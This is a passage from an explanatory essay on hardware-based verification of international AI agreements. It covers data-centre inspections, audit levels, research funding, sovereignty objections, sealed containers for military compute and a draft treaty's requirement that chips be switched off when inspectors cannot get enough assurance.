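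Ordinary inspections are further along. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates visits to data centres as ready for use, though they need many people and do not allow continuous monitoring. It also cites a scale of AI audits whose highest level includes surprise visits, destructive tests on chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's designers call this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

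Research money was scarce when the 2025 designs appeared. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for tamper-resistant devices that enforce rules on AI chips, and a further $2–10 million expected in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. They wrote that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no work.

### Would a rival accept this?

The obvious objection is that no great power would let a rival put cameras, network equipment and inspectors in its most valuable data centres. Chip makers would also resist, because joint checks on manufacturing could reveal their trade secrets. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, assesses technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, so a mechanism that looks workable in the survey could still be politically impossible.

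Both teams reply that states have accepted intrusive inspections before, when they wanted an agreement badly enough. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and their engineers worked together on ways to verify treaties. Baker and colleagues add that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 each led to unusually fast cooperation, and that a serious AI disaster might do the same.

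States may also refuse limits because they cannot check the other side. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he replied, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Cankaya and colleagues quote him to show that one-sided restraint is contested. Reliable inspection would address part of his concern, although he did not say he would accept it in American data centres.

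Negotiators could also make the designs less intrusive. They could begin with the newest chips, or let a state wait before opening its data for a check. States could build AI data centres away from secret military sites. For military computing, the Oxford team suggests sealed shipping containers, which both sides would inspect before the owner moved them to an undisclosed place. The team calls this idea highly speculative and admits that an inspector might find a container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing the response of the sensors inside.

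This reply is fairly convincing for commercial data centres, because inspectors there would normally see hashes and test results while the owner's code stayed hidden. It is much weaker for military ones, where even the amount of computing could be secret.

If the states wanted a limit before the technology was ready, they could switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would require owners to do this wherever inspectors could not get enough assurance. Inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that the chips stayed off. Checking that a chip is off reveals nothing about anyone's code or data and is far easier than checking what a running chip is doing. But the owner loses the use of the chips, and a government might find that harder to accept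 than the inspectors.
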